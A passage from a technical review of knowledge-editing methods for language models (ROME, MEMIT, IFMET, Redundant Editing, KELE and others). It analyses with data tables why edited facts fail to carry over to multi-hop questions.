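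In the formula for a ROME edit, if the two keys have the same length and we ignore the factor C⁻¹, the share of the edit that reaches a reworded prompt equals the keys' cosine similarity. The prompt would then receive about 80 per cent of the intended change at layer 5 but only about half at layer 25, which may not be enough for the new answer to overtake the old one. Real edits include C⁻¹, so these shares are only a rough guide. Similarity and recall decline together, but He and colleagues didn't test whether one causes the other, and they describe the decline in similarity as only part of the explanation.

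Their measurement probably understates the difficulty for two-hop questions, because both of the prompts they compared name the subject. In the Barcelona question, the deep layers look up the capital at the last token, "is", where the hidden state combines "Spain" with the relation and the rest of the sentence. The edit is triggered there only if this state produces a key similar to the one produced at the name "Spain". Even then, the new value may not work at the last token, because ROME chooses a vector that works when later layers read it from the subject token.

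To separate the effect of depth from the loss of recall, He and colleagues divide two-hop accuracy by recall of the reworded fact. Between layers 5 and 20, the ratio calculated from the table rises from 5 to 36 per cent for second-hop edits and falls from 31 to 10 per cent for first-hop edits. Depth therefore seems to matter a great deal once the loss of recall is removed, though most of its effect on second-hop edits does not show in the raw scores.

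The calculation assumes that the model answers two-hop questions correctly only when it also recalls the fact in a direct question. The model may sometimes answer the two-hop question correctly without doing so, especially after edits to layer 20, where recall is low. Some two-hop answers may also be right because the edit changes answers about other subjects. In the CounterFact test, specificity fell from 76.3 per cent for edits to layer 5 to 65.6 per cent for edits to layer 20, so the deeper edits changed more of those answers. If the model answers "Spain" for many buildings, it can answer the question about the tallest one correctly without identifying the Burj Khalifa.

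An edit also doesn't erase the old association, whichever layer it is made in. He and colleagues found that the original answer was still among the ten most likely tokens in 46 per cent of cases after an edit. So even when the edit is in the right layer, the new fact has to outweigh the old one each time the model uses it.

No single layer in the experiment worked well for both kinds of question. Layer 5 was best for first-hop edits and layer 20 for second-hop edits, but the average of the two scores fell from 16.1 per cent at layer 5 to 6.7 per cent at layer 20. Because an editor can't know in advance whether a fact will be used as the first or second hop, He and colleagues write copies of it into several layers. Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, instead adds a second edit to the deep layers, computed at the last token of a two-hop prompt.

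## Why an edit can fail when the fact is the first hop

When the edited fact is the first hop, the fact's subject appears in the question, so the edit takes effect at the right position and early enough for later layers to look up the second fact. The model still often gets the answer wrong. After He and colleagues edited layer 5 of GPT-J, the model answered only 28.3 per cent of these two-hop questions correctly, although it could recall both facts separately for at least 83 per cent of them.

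Some of these failures have nothing to do with editing, because unedited models also fail to combine facts they know, for example when the signal for the bridge entity is weak. Other failures come from the edit. If an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, a model asked for the mayor of Spain's capital may answer "Hartford" or may still name the mayor of Madrid, and these two mistakes have different causes.

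### Crowding-out by the edited object

In one of He and colleagues' examples, the edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, and the question asks which country the tallest building is in. The correct answer is now France, but the model may answer "Eiffel Tower". To measure how often the edited object displaces a correct answer, the researchers counted the questions the model got right (C), then removed the first-hop answer from its predictions and counted again (C_removed). The crowding-out rate is

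$$\frac{C_{\text{removed}} - C}{C_{\text{removed}}}$$

| Edited layer | Correct | Correct with first-hop answer removed | Crowding-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 125 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 85 | 121 | 29.8% |
| 10 | 69 | 113 | 38.9% |
| 15 | 61 | 84 | 27.4% |
| 20 | 28 | 30 | 6.7% |

The model edited at layer 5 gets 121 questions right when the first-hop answer is removed, almost as many as the unedited model. Crowding-out therefore accounts for nearly all the accuracy lost to this edit. It explains little of the failure at layer 20, where the model rarely gets the right answer even with the first-hop answer removed. The counts don't match the accuracy figures from the same paper (28.3 per cent of 240 questions is 68, not 85), so they are more useful for comparing layers than for estimating how many questions fail.

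The same effect appears in the probabilities a model gives to answers. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) made edits such as changing the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs, then asked questions such as "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" The table gives their results for GPT-J in per cent. The first three columns are average probabilities, and the last two show how often the correct answer was more probable than its competitor.

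| Method | Edited object | Old answer | Correct answer | Correct beats edited object | Correct beats old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.3 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 94.2 | 30.7 |
| ROME | 41.0 | 3.7 | 18.0 | 34.9 | 80.9 |
| MEMIT | 25.8 | 5.8 | 18.5 | 50.5 | 75.7 |

ROME more than triples the probability of the correct answer, so the model uses the edited fact in some of these questions. But "Steve Jobs", which makes no sense as the name of a university, becomes far more probable still. After a ROME edit, the edited object is more probable than the correct answer in about 65 per cent of cases, while the old answer is more probable than the correct one in only about 19 per cent. Crowding-out therefore seems to be a more common obstacle for first-hop edits than the return of the old answer.

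### Spill-over to the subject's other relations

Crowding-out is probably one form of a more general side effect. The mayor question names Spain but asks for something other than its capital. If the edit makes the model answer "Hartford" to almost any question about Spain, it will do so here too.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, tested GPT-J on unrelated facts about edited subjects. For example, they used the prompt "The color of Eiffel Tower is" after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York. The unedited model gave the true answer a higher probability than the edited object on 79.7 per cent of such prompts. This fell to 11.9 per cent after ROME, 17.4 after MEMIT and 27.7 after PMET. After ROME, the average probability was 48.4 per cent for the edited object and 3.3 for the true answer. The usual specificity test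 misses this damage because it uses prompts about other subjects, where ROME lowered the score only from 82.4 to 79.5 per cent.

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute the spill-over to the position of the edit. In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", ROME acts at "Reus", where attention can't reach the later words that specify the relation. The edit therefore has the same effect at that token whether the rest of the prompt is about citizenship or marriage. Even when a prompt puts the relation first, as in "The capital of Spain is", the subject's key in early layers still mostly reflects the name.

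To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues moved the edit to the last token of the relation and to a later layer (18 in GPT-J), and added a constraint to protect other subjects. This preserved 83.3 per cent of unrelated facts about the edited subject, compared with 48.5 per cent for ROME. But success on reworded prompts fell from 99.0 to 74.2 per cent, and specificity for other subjects fell from 79.4 to 65.5 per cent.

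Attention helps the edited object dominate the model's output. Wang, Tang and colleagues found that the more an edit changed the last token's attention weights, the more probable the edited object became (a correlation of 0.62 on prompts about other relations). The correlation was strongest for extra attention to the edited subject. When they restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the edited object's probability fell by 54.0 per cent in one test and 89.6 per cent in the other. Restoring the weights may not help with two-hop questions, because there the last token needs the new bridge entity, which also comes from the edited subject's position.

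Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* that edits may also cause more side effects when the subject has relations to many objects, as a country does. How susceptible facts were to these side effects also depended on how similar their relations were to one another in the model.

### A target value trained only to produce a word

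ROME's search for a target value rewards only the right answer to the edit prompt, so later layers may be unable to use that value to look up Hartford's mayor.

In *STEAM*, Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared edited facts with facts that have the same object but were learned in training. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to London, they recorded the hidden states at the end of "Eiffel Tower is located in" and of prompts the model already completed with "London", such as "River Thames flows through". The edited fact's states followed a separate path through the layers. Measured with the logit lens, the probability of "London" rose gradually for the facts learned in training, but for the edited fact it rose sharply in the middle layers and soon levelled off.

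They then added a term to the search that pulls the states in layers 13 to 17 towards the average state for the ordinary prompts. On questions that require reasoning with the edited fact, GPT-J's score rose from 32.4 to 37.0 per cent. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B gained 2.0 and 3.1 points. The gains may be small partly because all the ordinary prompts have London as their answer. The method makes the edited state more like London as an output, but the second hop uses London as the subject of another fact. The experiments on small transformers showed that a model can represent the same entity differently in these two roles.

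Zhang, Ye and colleagues tried a different reference. They ran the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt, then searched for a value that made the edited model's subject representation and output resemble those from that run. Adding this to ROME lowered the edited object's average probability on multi-hop questions from 41.0 to 11.1 per cent. The correct answer was more probable than the edited object in 69.8 per cent of cases, up from 34.9. But the correct answer's own probability fell slightly, from 18.0 to 17.2 per cent, so the method made the edited object less likely without making the model better at finding the second fact.

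### How the old fact survives

A rank-one edit doesn't erase the old fact. The old answer often stays among the model's most likely answers, as He and colleagues found. If the model still partly retrieves "Madrid" as the capital, later layers may retrieve Madrid's mayor.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, tested whether such remnants matter. After an edit, they gave the model the edit prompt and calculated a Retain Score for the old object o:

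$$RS = \frac{D_o - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here D_o is the model's score for o before the softmax, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores across the whole vocabulary. They edited GPT-J with ROME and grouped MQuAKE questions by this measure. When more of the old fact remained, the model gave the old multi-hop answer more often and the correct one less often.

This correlation is weak evidence of a cause. The researchers added up the scores for chains with several edits, so a high total may just mean that the chain had more edits, which makes a question harder anyway. Well-known facts may also leave higher scores, and the model may have several other ways to reach their old answers.

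Their editing method, KELE, provides a more direct test. It keeps ROME's update formula but adds a penalty to the search for the target value:

$$L_e = \max(0,\; D_o - D_k)$$

D_k is the k-th highest score in the vocabulary. The penalty lowers the old object's rank and stops once the rank is low enough, which limits the damage to the rest of the model. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 3,000 MQuAKE instances with GPT-J.

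| Type of prompt | Correct answer, ROME | Correct answer, KELE | Old answer, ROME | Old answer, KELE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, without examples | 7.5 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 9.2 |
| Direct, with examples | 8.7 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| Steps written out | 27.5 | 43.2 | 28.7 | 19.5 |
| Average | 14.6 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 13.0 |

On average, correct answers rose by 9.5 points but old answers fell by only 5.4, so at least 4 points of the gain came from questions that ROME had got wrong in some other way. Erasure may not explain the whole gain, because KELE edited layer 12 for these questions, while ROME kept its much shallower default. The researchers also varied the strength of the erasure penalty, which is a better test of its effect. A stronger penalty steadily reduced the number of old answers, but GPT-J gave the most correct answers with a mild one. In GPT-2 XL, the gain over ROME was much smaller,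 from 10.3 to 12.0 per cent.

More recent work confirms that the old facts are recoverable. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a mask that sets between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of an edited matrix's entries to zero, depending on the model and method. They used the same mask for every edit. Across GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen2.5, the mask made the old object more probable than the new one for 68 to 82 per cent of the facts not used to train it. A mask shared by all facts can't contain their individual answers, so those answers must still be in the models' weights.

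Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts, mainly by amplifying attention to the edited signal, and that this is why edits fail to carry over to related facts. But their experiments used single-fact prompts, so the link to multi-hop failure is an inference.

The context can also bring an old fact back. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed a Wikipedia summary of the old object before the edit prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer in 55.0 per cent of cases after ROME and 72.5 per cent after AlphaEdit. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers selected cases in which edited models had shown this behaviour. The summary also names the old object, so the model could copy it from the prompt. Nevertheless, the researchers found that some attention heads (the parallel units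 within an attention layer) in later layers contribute the old answer at the last token, far from the weights that ROME edits.

### Shortcuts past the bridge entity

A model may also reach the old final answer without retrieving the bridge entity. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which continent will host the next Olympic Games, in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*. If the training text often mentioned those Games together with Asia, the model may have learned that association directly. Editing the host country from Japan to France then leaves the answer as Asia, when it should change to Europe.

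Such associations are plausible for many MQuAKE questions. In more than two-thirds of 3,000 instances, the first entity and the original final answer appeared together in at least one Wikipedia paragraph. For a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared in the same paragraph about 35,000 times.

Ju and colleagues counted a failure as a shortcut if the edited model answered every single-hop question correctly but gave the old answer to the multi-hop question. With ROME and MEMIT, this happened for at least one of the three wordings in 15 to 19 per cent of instances for GPT-J and 22 to 24 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B. However, a surviving copy of the old first-hop or second-hop fact would produce the same pattern, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on how often shortcuts cause failures than to an estimate.

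Two further results support the shortcut explanation. Instances in which all three wordings failed this way had higher co-occurrence counts. For instances whose two ends co-occurred more than ten times, the researchers also zeroed neurons that contributed strongly to the multi-hop answer. In LLaMA-2-7B edited with ROME, this reduced shortcut failures from 32.1 to 25.4 per cent, but successes rose only from 17.7 to 19.2 per cent. In GPT-J, shortcut failures fell from 18.8 to 17.5 per cent.

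Neither result rules out the alternatives. Entities that often appear together also tend to be well known, and a model may store facts about them in more places. The neurons matter for the answer however the model reaches it, so some may be part of an ordinary two-step lookup.

### Separating the causes

Surviving facts and shortcuts also affect second-hop edits. In the Barcelona question, the model can still retrieve Madrid as the capital of Spain, or it may associate Barcelona with Madrid directly. Crowding-out does no harm in this case because the edited object, "Hartford", is the correct answer. Later layers also don't need to use "Hartford" as a subject unless the question continues with another hop.

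An experiment on first-hop edits could start by recording which wrong answer the model gives, since "Hartford" and the mayor of Madrid both count as wrong in an accuracy score. If the answer is "Hartford", a researcher can remove it from the candidates, as He and colleagues did. If the right mayor then comes first, the model had completed the second hop, but "Hartford" was crowding out the answer. If not, the researcher could replace the edited state with one from an ordinary sentence about Hartford. If the model then answers correctly, that would suggest it stores the second fact but can't retrieve it from the edited value.

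If the model names the mayor of Madrid, the useful test is to suppress "Madrid" in the hidden states before the second lookup. This should make the old answer less likely if the model still uses the old first-hop fact, but have little effect if it associates Spain directly with the mayor. For a second-hop edit, the corresponding test is to suppress "Spain". Zhang, Li and colleagues did this in the unedited GPT-J and found that the answer became less likely, so shortcuts can't account for all of its two-hop answers. Running the same test on edited models, using only questions they answer with the old fact, would show how many of those failures still pass through the bridge entity.

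## Editing deeper layers as well

If a model looks up second-hop facts in its later layers, an editing method can try to change the fact there too. Two methods do this in GPT-J. Zhang and colleagues based IFMET on their analysis of where a model retrieves the second fact in a two-hop question. It makes one edit in the shallow layers and another in the deep ones. Redundant Editing, from He and colleagues, repeats a ROME edit in up to six layers. Both methods make the model several times more accurate when the edited fact is the second hop. But the correct answer to such a question is the newly written object, so a model that gives this object too readily will also score well.

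### IFMET as an algorithm

IFMET (Interpretability-Guided Furtherance Model Editing in a Transformer) runs PMET twice. For a batch of edits (s, r, o → o*), it works as follows:

1. Run PMET as usual on layers 3 to 8, using the subject token of a single-hop prompt for each edit.
2. For each edit, find a prefix fact (s′, r′, s), whose object is the edited subject. Join it to the edited fact to form a two-hop prompt that describes s without naming it.
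3. Search for another value that makes the model produce o*, this time at the last token of the two-hop prompt.
4. Update the MLP output matrices in layers 16 to 20 so that the key at the last token retrieves this value.

Both updates use MEMIT's formula, and Yao and colleagues describe IFMET as an extension of MEMIT. The two runs differ in what the keys represent. Here is how they apply to the Spain edit:

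| | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The capital city of Spain is | The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is |
| Position | "Spain" | The final "is" |
| Layers | 3–8 | 16–20 |
| What the key reflects | The name "Spain" | Spain as the model has inferred it, the relation and the rest of the sentence |

After the first edit, the model probably still answers "Madrid" to the Barcelona prompt, so the second search is for a change at the final "is" that makes it answer "Hartford" instead. GPT-J's information about the bridge entity peaks at the last token in layers 15 to 17, so the keys in layers 16 to 20 should contain a lot of information about Spain.

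One test question for this edit asks for the capital of Manuel Almunia's country of citizenship. Neither edit prompt mentions Almunia. The second edit can help only if the question produces a last-token key similar to the one from the Barcelona prompt. This should happen if the model infers that Almunia is Spanish.

The second edit makes the model produce "Hartford" as an answer. Shi objects that the edit changes where the model stores the answer but not how it represents the bridge entity. The edit therefore does little to help the model answer a question that continues from Hartford to its mayor.

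### Finding the prefix facts

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,615 subjects from MQuAKE and searched Wikidata for facts with one of these subjects as the object, such as (Barcelona, country, Spain). They allowed only relations that occur in MQuAKE, discarded facts the model could not recall, and used at most three prefix facts per relation for each edit. Discarding those facts is important because if the model can't recall that Barcelona is in Spain, the last token won't contain "Spain", and the second edit will tie "Hartford" to something else.

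The model can also supply the prefix facts itself. The researchers gave LLaMA-2-7B sentences with a gap, such as "The country that has nationals ___ is located in the continent of Asia", and asked it to fill in a name. They did not filter the results, and their worked examples contained mistakes, including a book called "Holly Potter". LLaMA-2-7B still answered 26.9 per cent of multi-hop questions correctly with these prefixes, compared with 28.4 per cent with the Wikidata prefixes and 16.4 per cent after PMET alone. When the researchers made 100 edits at once, the gap between the two sources widened, with 22.5 per cent correct using the model's prefixes and 27.3 per cent using Wikidata's.

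### Accuracy by position of the edit

The table shows, in per cent, how GPT-J answered 3,000 MQuAKE questions without writing out its steps. The researchers applied the edits for one question at a time.

| Position of edits | New answer, PMET | New answer, IFMET | Old answer, PMET | Old answer, IFMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of chain (1,824 questions) | 12.1 | 20.2 | 23.6 | 20.2 |
| Middle of chain (390) | 16.1 | 15.3 | 35.7 | 34.3 |
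| End of chain (786) | 6.5 | 33.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |
| All | 11.2 | 23.0 | 30.0 | 23.1 |

Accuracy improves most for edits at the end of the chain, as the layer explanation predicts. It rises from 6.5 to 33.4 per cent, and the model gives the old answer much less often. The unedited model gave the original answer to 44.3 per cent of these questions, so accuracy with IFMET is about three-quarters of that level. These questions make up a quarter of the set but account for about 60 per cent of the overall gain.

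Accuracy also rises for edits at the start of the chain. Some chains in this group have several consecutive edited facts, so their questions also depend on an edited fact whose subject doesn't appear in the question.

The deep edit doesn't help at all when the edited fact is in the middle of a chain. The shallow edit should miss such a fact too, because the question doesn't name its subject. One likely reason the deep edit fails is that the model needs the new object for another lookup, and a change at the last token in layers 16 to 20 comes too late for that.

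The results with written steps are harder to explain by layer depth. Once the model has written "Spain", the first edit should be enough, so the second should add little. Yet for edits at the end of the chain, IFMET raises accuracy with written steps from 11.9 to 35.2 per cent, almost as large a gain as for direct answers. Part of IFMET's benefit may therefore come from strengthening the new fact in general, not from putting it at the right depth.

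IFMET's advantage shrinks when it makes many edits at once. Its accuracy falls to 18.8 per cent with the edits from 1,000 instances and 16.1 per cent with 3,000, while PMET stays between 11 and 12 per cent. The comparison with PMET is the most useful one in the paper. Zhang and colleagues also compare their direct-answer results with MEMIT figures, but those figures match the original MQuAKE results for written steps, so the two aren't directly comparable.

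### Why the prompt and the depth have to match

Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the second edit at a time to see which parts matter. The table gives results for GPT-J as percentages, again with one case edited at a time. The columns for the edit prompt and reworded prompts show how often the new object was more probable than the old one.

| Version | Multi-hop accuracy | Edit prompt | Reworded prompts | Specificity |
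|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edit only (PMET) | 15.9 | 88.2 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| Full IFMET | 28.4 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 69.9 |
| Second edit uses a single-hop prompt | 17.7 | 100.0 | 86.2 | 77.7 |
| Second edit is in shallow layers | 15.1 | 99.6 | 86.9 | 70.3 |
| Second edit is not at the last token | 18.1 | 88.2 | 86.2 | 78.6 |
| Second edit only | 23.1 | 66.6 | 41.5 | 62.6 |

The multi-hop scores are consistent with a sample of 458 questions. If that is the sample size, editing the deep layers with a single-hop prompt gives eight more correct answers than PMET, and editing the shallow layers with a two-hop prompt gives four fewer. Editing the deep layers with a two-hop prompt gives 57 more than PMET.

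The formula for an edit suggests why neither change works alone. At layers 3 to 8, the last token of the Barcelona prompt probably contains little information about Spain. Its key mostly reflects the word "is" and the surrounding sentence, so the edit responds to the prompt's form instead of the country. This would explain why the shallow version lowers specificity by about 8 points without making multi-hop answers more accurate.

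A single-hop prompt has the opposite problem in the deep layers, because in GPT-J "Spain" isn't prominent at the prompt's last token until after the answer has appeared. The key there may therefore have little in common with the one a two-hop question produces. The second search may also simply have little to change, because the first edit has usually made the model prefer "Hartford" on the direct prompt already.

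The edit's position matters for a similar reason. IFMET's alternative to the last token is the subject token, which in the two-hop prompt would be the end of "Barcelona". An edit there attaches the new value to Barcelona, so a question about Almunia won't trigger it. Editing the subject token also leaves specificity and performance on the edit prompt exactly as they were after PMET, as we would expect if the second edit rarely takes effect.

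The second edit alone produces more than half of the multi-hop gain, but the new object ranks above the old one on only 41.5 per cent of reworded direct prompts. An edit based on a description of Spain doesn't reliably work when the prompt names Spain, just as an edit based on the name doesn't work when the prompt uses a description.

The ablations showed a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-7B. The full method scored 28.4 per cent and PMET scored 16.4 per cent. Changing the prompt, depth or position of the second edit reduced the full method's accuracy to between 15.3 and 19.4 per cent.

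Full IFMET lowers specificity from 78.6 to 69.9 per cent in GPT-J and from 73.4 to 65.5 in LLaMA-2-7B. It also takes longer. An average edit to GPT-J takes 9.7 seconds instead of 5.0, and an edit to LLaMA-2-7B takes 3.4 seconds instead of 2.0. (The paper's text puts the increase for GPT-J at about 2.5 times, but these timings give 1.9.)

### Redundant Editing

He et al. use no two-hop prompts. They run ROME separately for each chosen layer, starting from the original model each time, and then load all the edited matrices into one model. When answering a question, the model can then use a copy of the fact in a layer after the bridge entity has appeared and, if there is another hop, early enough for the next lookup.

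They tested combinations of up to six layers in GPT-J. The two-hop columns below come from MQuAKE, and the average gives both kinds of edit equal weight. Specificity and fluency come from 100 CounterFact edits. Fluency measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences in the model's text, so a low score means the text is repetitive.

| Edited layers | First-hop edit, % | Second-hop edit, % | Average, % | Specificity, % | Fluency |
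|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 | 620.9 |
| 5, 20 | 27.5 | 6.4 | 17.0 | 60.8 | 515.4 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 | 461.8 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4 | 16.2 | 20.4 | 38.8 | 387.7 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 16.8 | 255.2 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 289.8 |

After edits to both layers 5 and 20, the model correctly answers only 6.4 per cent of questions with second-hop edits, compared with 10.0 per cent after edits to layer 20 alone. This suggests that one early copy and one late copy of a fact are not enough. Accuracy rises substantially only when the layers in between are also edited. He et al. suggest that the copies in these middle layers are more useful because they come after the model has identified the bridge entity but still carry over to new wordings better than an edit to layer 20.

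Average accuracy nearly doubles, from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent, but all of the improvement comes from second-hop edits, while accuracy on first-hop edits falls from 28.3 to 23.3 per cent. Extra copies strengthen the edited object, which then displaces the correct answer more often, and the crowding-out rate rises from 29.8 per cent with one edited layer to 55.8 per cent with six. Even after the researchers removed the first-hop answer from the predictions, there were only 52 correct answers with six edited layers, compared with 121 with layer 5 alone, so the extra edits seem to harm the second lookup as well.

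The side effects make the six-layer version impractical for most uses. Specificity is 17.0 per cent, meaning the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new object than to the true answer on 83 per cent of prompts about similar subjects. The edited model's text also becomes highly repetitive.

The way the method combines its edits may explain both the gain and the damage. MEMIT divides one change among several layers, but Redundant Editing writes a full-strength change into each. If an input k receives a share α_l(k) of the change at layer l, the combined effect is roughly

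$$\sum_{l \in L} \alpha_l(k)$$

times a full change, where L is the set of edited layers. Suppose a description of the Burj Khalifa matches the edited key only weakly, with α = 0.2 at each layer. One edit then delivers a fifth of the intended change, but six deliver 1.2 times that change. The model can now use the edited fact without a close match. But another building whose name matches equally weakly receives the same total, so the model is likely to move that building to Spain too. This calculation ignores differences between the layers' changes and the effect of each edit on the inputs to later layers.

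### Leakage of the new object

An edit leaks when the model also gives the new object as the answer for other subjects, such as naming Hartford as the capital of Portugal. Leakage can raise multi-hop scores when the new object is also the correct final answer, as it was in 241 of 300 two-hop cases for Qwen2.5-7B in the version of MQuAKE that Shi used. Shi found a similar difference between question types on RippleEdits, another editing benchmark. After plain fine-tuning, which preserves few facts about other subjects, three models answered 76 to 80 per cent of questions correctly when the written object was the answer, but only 26 to 30 per cent when it was the bridge entity. The 76 to 80 per cent range is based on only 25 to 40 questions per model.

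Ordinary ROME edits leak little from one subject to another. Zhang, Ye and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J, such as the founder of Microsoft, then asked about the same relation for other subjects, such as the founder of Amazon. The model gave the edited object an average probability of 0.3 per cent before editing, 2.5 per cent after ROME and 56.5 per cent after fine-tuning. Leakage therefore can't explain much of a single shallow edit's success, but it can explain more when extra edits are added.

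Redundant Editing's loss of specificity makes leakage a serious concern. The six-layer version's two-hop accuracy of 39.8 per cent also looks high given how often the model fails the first hop. After second-hop edits to six layers, GPT-J answered the unedited first-hop question correctly in only 50.1 per cent of cases, down from 74.9 per cent with one edited layer. If every correct two-hop answer depended on the first hop, GPT-J must have completed the second hop in at least 79 per cent of the cases where it answered the first correctly (39.8 divided by 50.1). By comparison, unedited GPT-J answered only 43.4 per cent of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions correctly, even though it could answer each hop separately.

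But the first-hop result has another possible explanation. When asked to name the world's tallest building, the model may correctly identify the Burj Khalifa internally, which then triggers the edit and makes the model answer "Spain". If so, the first hop would still work inside a two-hop question, even though the model answers the first-hop question incorrectly when asked directly.

Two other results suggest that leakage is only part of the explanation. Editing six layers instead of five raised accuracy on second-hop edits from 25.3 to 39.8 per cent, while specificity barely changed. After first-hop edits to six layers, GPT-J still answered 88.3 per cent of the unedited second-hop questions correctly, so it doesn't give the new object to every question. However, those questions ask for a different relation from the edited one, and leakage is most likely on questions that ask for the same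 relation.

IFMET loses much less specificity, and its ablations provide some evidence against leakage. Moving the second edit to the shallow layers gives almost the same specificity as the full method in both models (70.3 against 69.9 per cent in GPT-J, and 65.6 against 65.5 in LLaMA-2-7B), but multi-hop accuracy is about 13 points lower. If a general preference for the new object produced IFMET's gain, the shallow version should have gained too.

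This comparison would be more convincing if the specificity test used two-hop prompts. Zhang and colleagues followed CounterFact, whose test prompts name a similar subject. IFMET's second edit may leak more when a prompt describes another country the way the edit prompt described Spain.

To see why, suppose the key at the last token consists of three independent parts of equal size: the country, the relation and the wording of the description. Suppose also that the edit fits its own prompts exactly and that the weighting by C⁻¹ can be ignored. After an edit based on the Barcelona prompt, a prompt for Spain's capital that describes the country in a new way matches the country and the relation. "The capital city of the country where Porto is located is" matches the relation and the wording. Both prompts therefore receive two-thirds of the change, although only the first should.

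Using several descriptions of Spain helps to separate them. If the edit fits n prompts that differ only in wording, the shares are

$$\text{new description of Spain: } \frac{2n}{2n+1}, \qquad \text{Porto prompt: } \frac{n+1}{2n+1}$$

With three prompts, the new description receives 86 per cent of the change and the Porto prompt 57 per cent. Adding prompts brings the new description's share close to 100 per cent, but the Porto prompt's share never falls below half because every prompt asks for a capital. Real keys don't divide so neatly, and weighting by C⁻¹ may reduce the shared parts. Still, the example suggests that a researcher could, as a useful control, ask the edited model for the capital of the country where Porto is located and count how often it answers "Hartford" instead of "Lisbon".

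### Overlap between the edit prompts and the test questions

IFMET could also score well because its edit prompts resemble the test questions. The prefix facts use only MQuAKE's own relations, so the second edit uses the same kinds of two-hop chain as the test. The wording can also be similar. The Barcelona prompt and the Almunia question both contain "the capital city of the country where", followed by a name and a short phrase, although one is an unfinished sentence and the other a question. A good score therefore doesn't show that the edit would work with an unfamiliar relation or a very different description.

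A prefix fact might even be the first hop of the test question, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe removing such cases. The risk is small for Spain, because thousands of people and places are linked to it, but larger for an obscure subject. If a person founded only one company, a prefix fact that describes this person as a founder has to use that company, and the test question may use it too. The second edit would then train the model on almost the same question as the test.

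*K-Edit* (2025), which presents an editing method that also adds related facts, considers the same objection. It compares the full method with a version designed to test generalisation. On questions with a single edited hop, accuracy differed by only 2.8 per cent, and not at all when the model wrote out its steps. But the extra gain from memorised associations came mostly on two-hop questions, the kind most similar to IFMET's edit prompts. The small difference is reassuring for *K-Edit*, but IFMET trains on different prompts and would need its own test.

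Shi tested the effect of overlap more directly on LEGIBLE, a fine-tuning method that trains on phrases such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the subject's name. About a quarter of the test questions contained one of the training phrases word for word. Qwen2.5-7B answered 75 per cent of these correctly and 69 per cent of the rest, and the difference was no more than 2 points in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. IFMET's test questions could be split in a similar way, by whether they share a prefix fact, a relation or only a few words with the edit prompts. If accuracy on second-hop edits stayed near 33 per cent when the prefix relation was unfamiliar, overlap would be unlikely to explain the gain.

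## Editing neurons and circuits instead of fixed layers

IFMET and Redundant Editing change the same layers for every fact. Other methods first try to find the parts of the model used to answer a multi-hop question. Some score individual neurons or trace the connections between components. Another leaves the choice to training, using tasks that need the new fact at different depths. All of them change whole weight matrices in the end, so they should be judged by whether their way of choosing works better than a simpler one.

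### Copying an attention output

CREME, an early example from 2024, edits attention instead of MLP layers. Li and colleagues, who devised the test that suppresses the bridge entity, had found that replacing the attention output at the last token in layer 18 or 19 best repaired a failed two-hop answer. CREME writes this repair into the weights. In one example, LLaMA-2-7B wrongly names France as the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective created by the American Edgar Allan Poe.

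1. Run the two-hop prompt and save the input to the attention output matrix at the last token. This is the key.
2. Run a prompt that names Poe and save the output of the same matrix at the last token. This is the value.
3. Apply ROME's formula to the matrix, so that the key retrieves the value.

The method needs only a prompt that names the bridge entity, not a search for a value or the correct answer. After the edit, the model's answer to where Dupin's creator died also changed from Paris to Baltimore, so the copied value seems to carry information about Poe, not just the answer "United States".

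After CREME edited LLaMA-2-7B, the correct answer was more probable than the model's original wrong answer on 87.5 per cent of edit prompts, up from 59.5 per cent. On reworded prompts, the share rose from 35.7 to 52.9 per cent. The probability of the correct answer to other questions with the same first hop rose by 127 per cent on average, although answers that started out very improbable can strongly affect an average of relative gains.

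CREME repairs how the model uses facts it already has and does not update any facts. In principle, it could extend a ROME edit by taking the value from the edited model's run on "The capital of Spain is" and the key from the Barcelona prompt. Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Scoring neurons

Each neuron in an MLP layer has a vector of input weights, which determines how strongly it activates, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. *ACE* presents an editing method that looks for two kinds of neuron. "Value" neurons raise the probability of the answer directly. "Query" neurons activate value neurons in later layers and may do nothing for the answer themselves. (Neither term has to do with the queries and values in attention.)

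If c is what a neuron adds to the residual stream h, its value score for an answer w is

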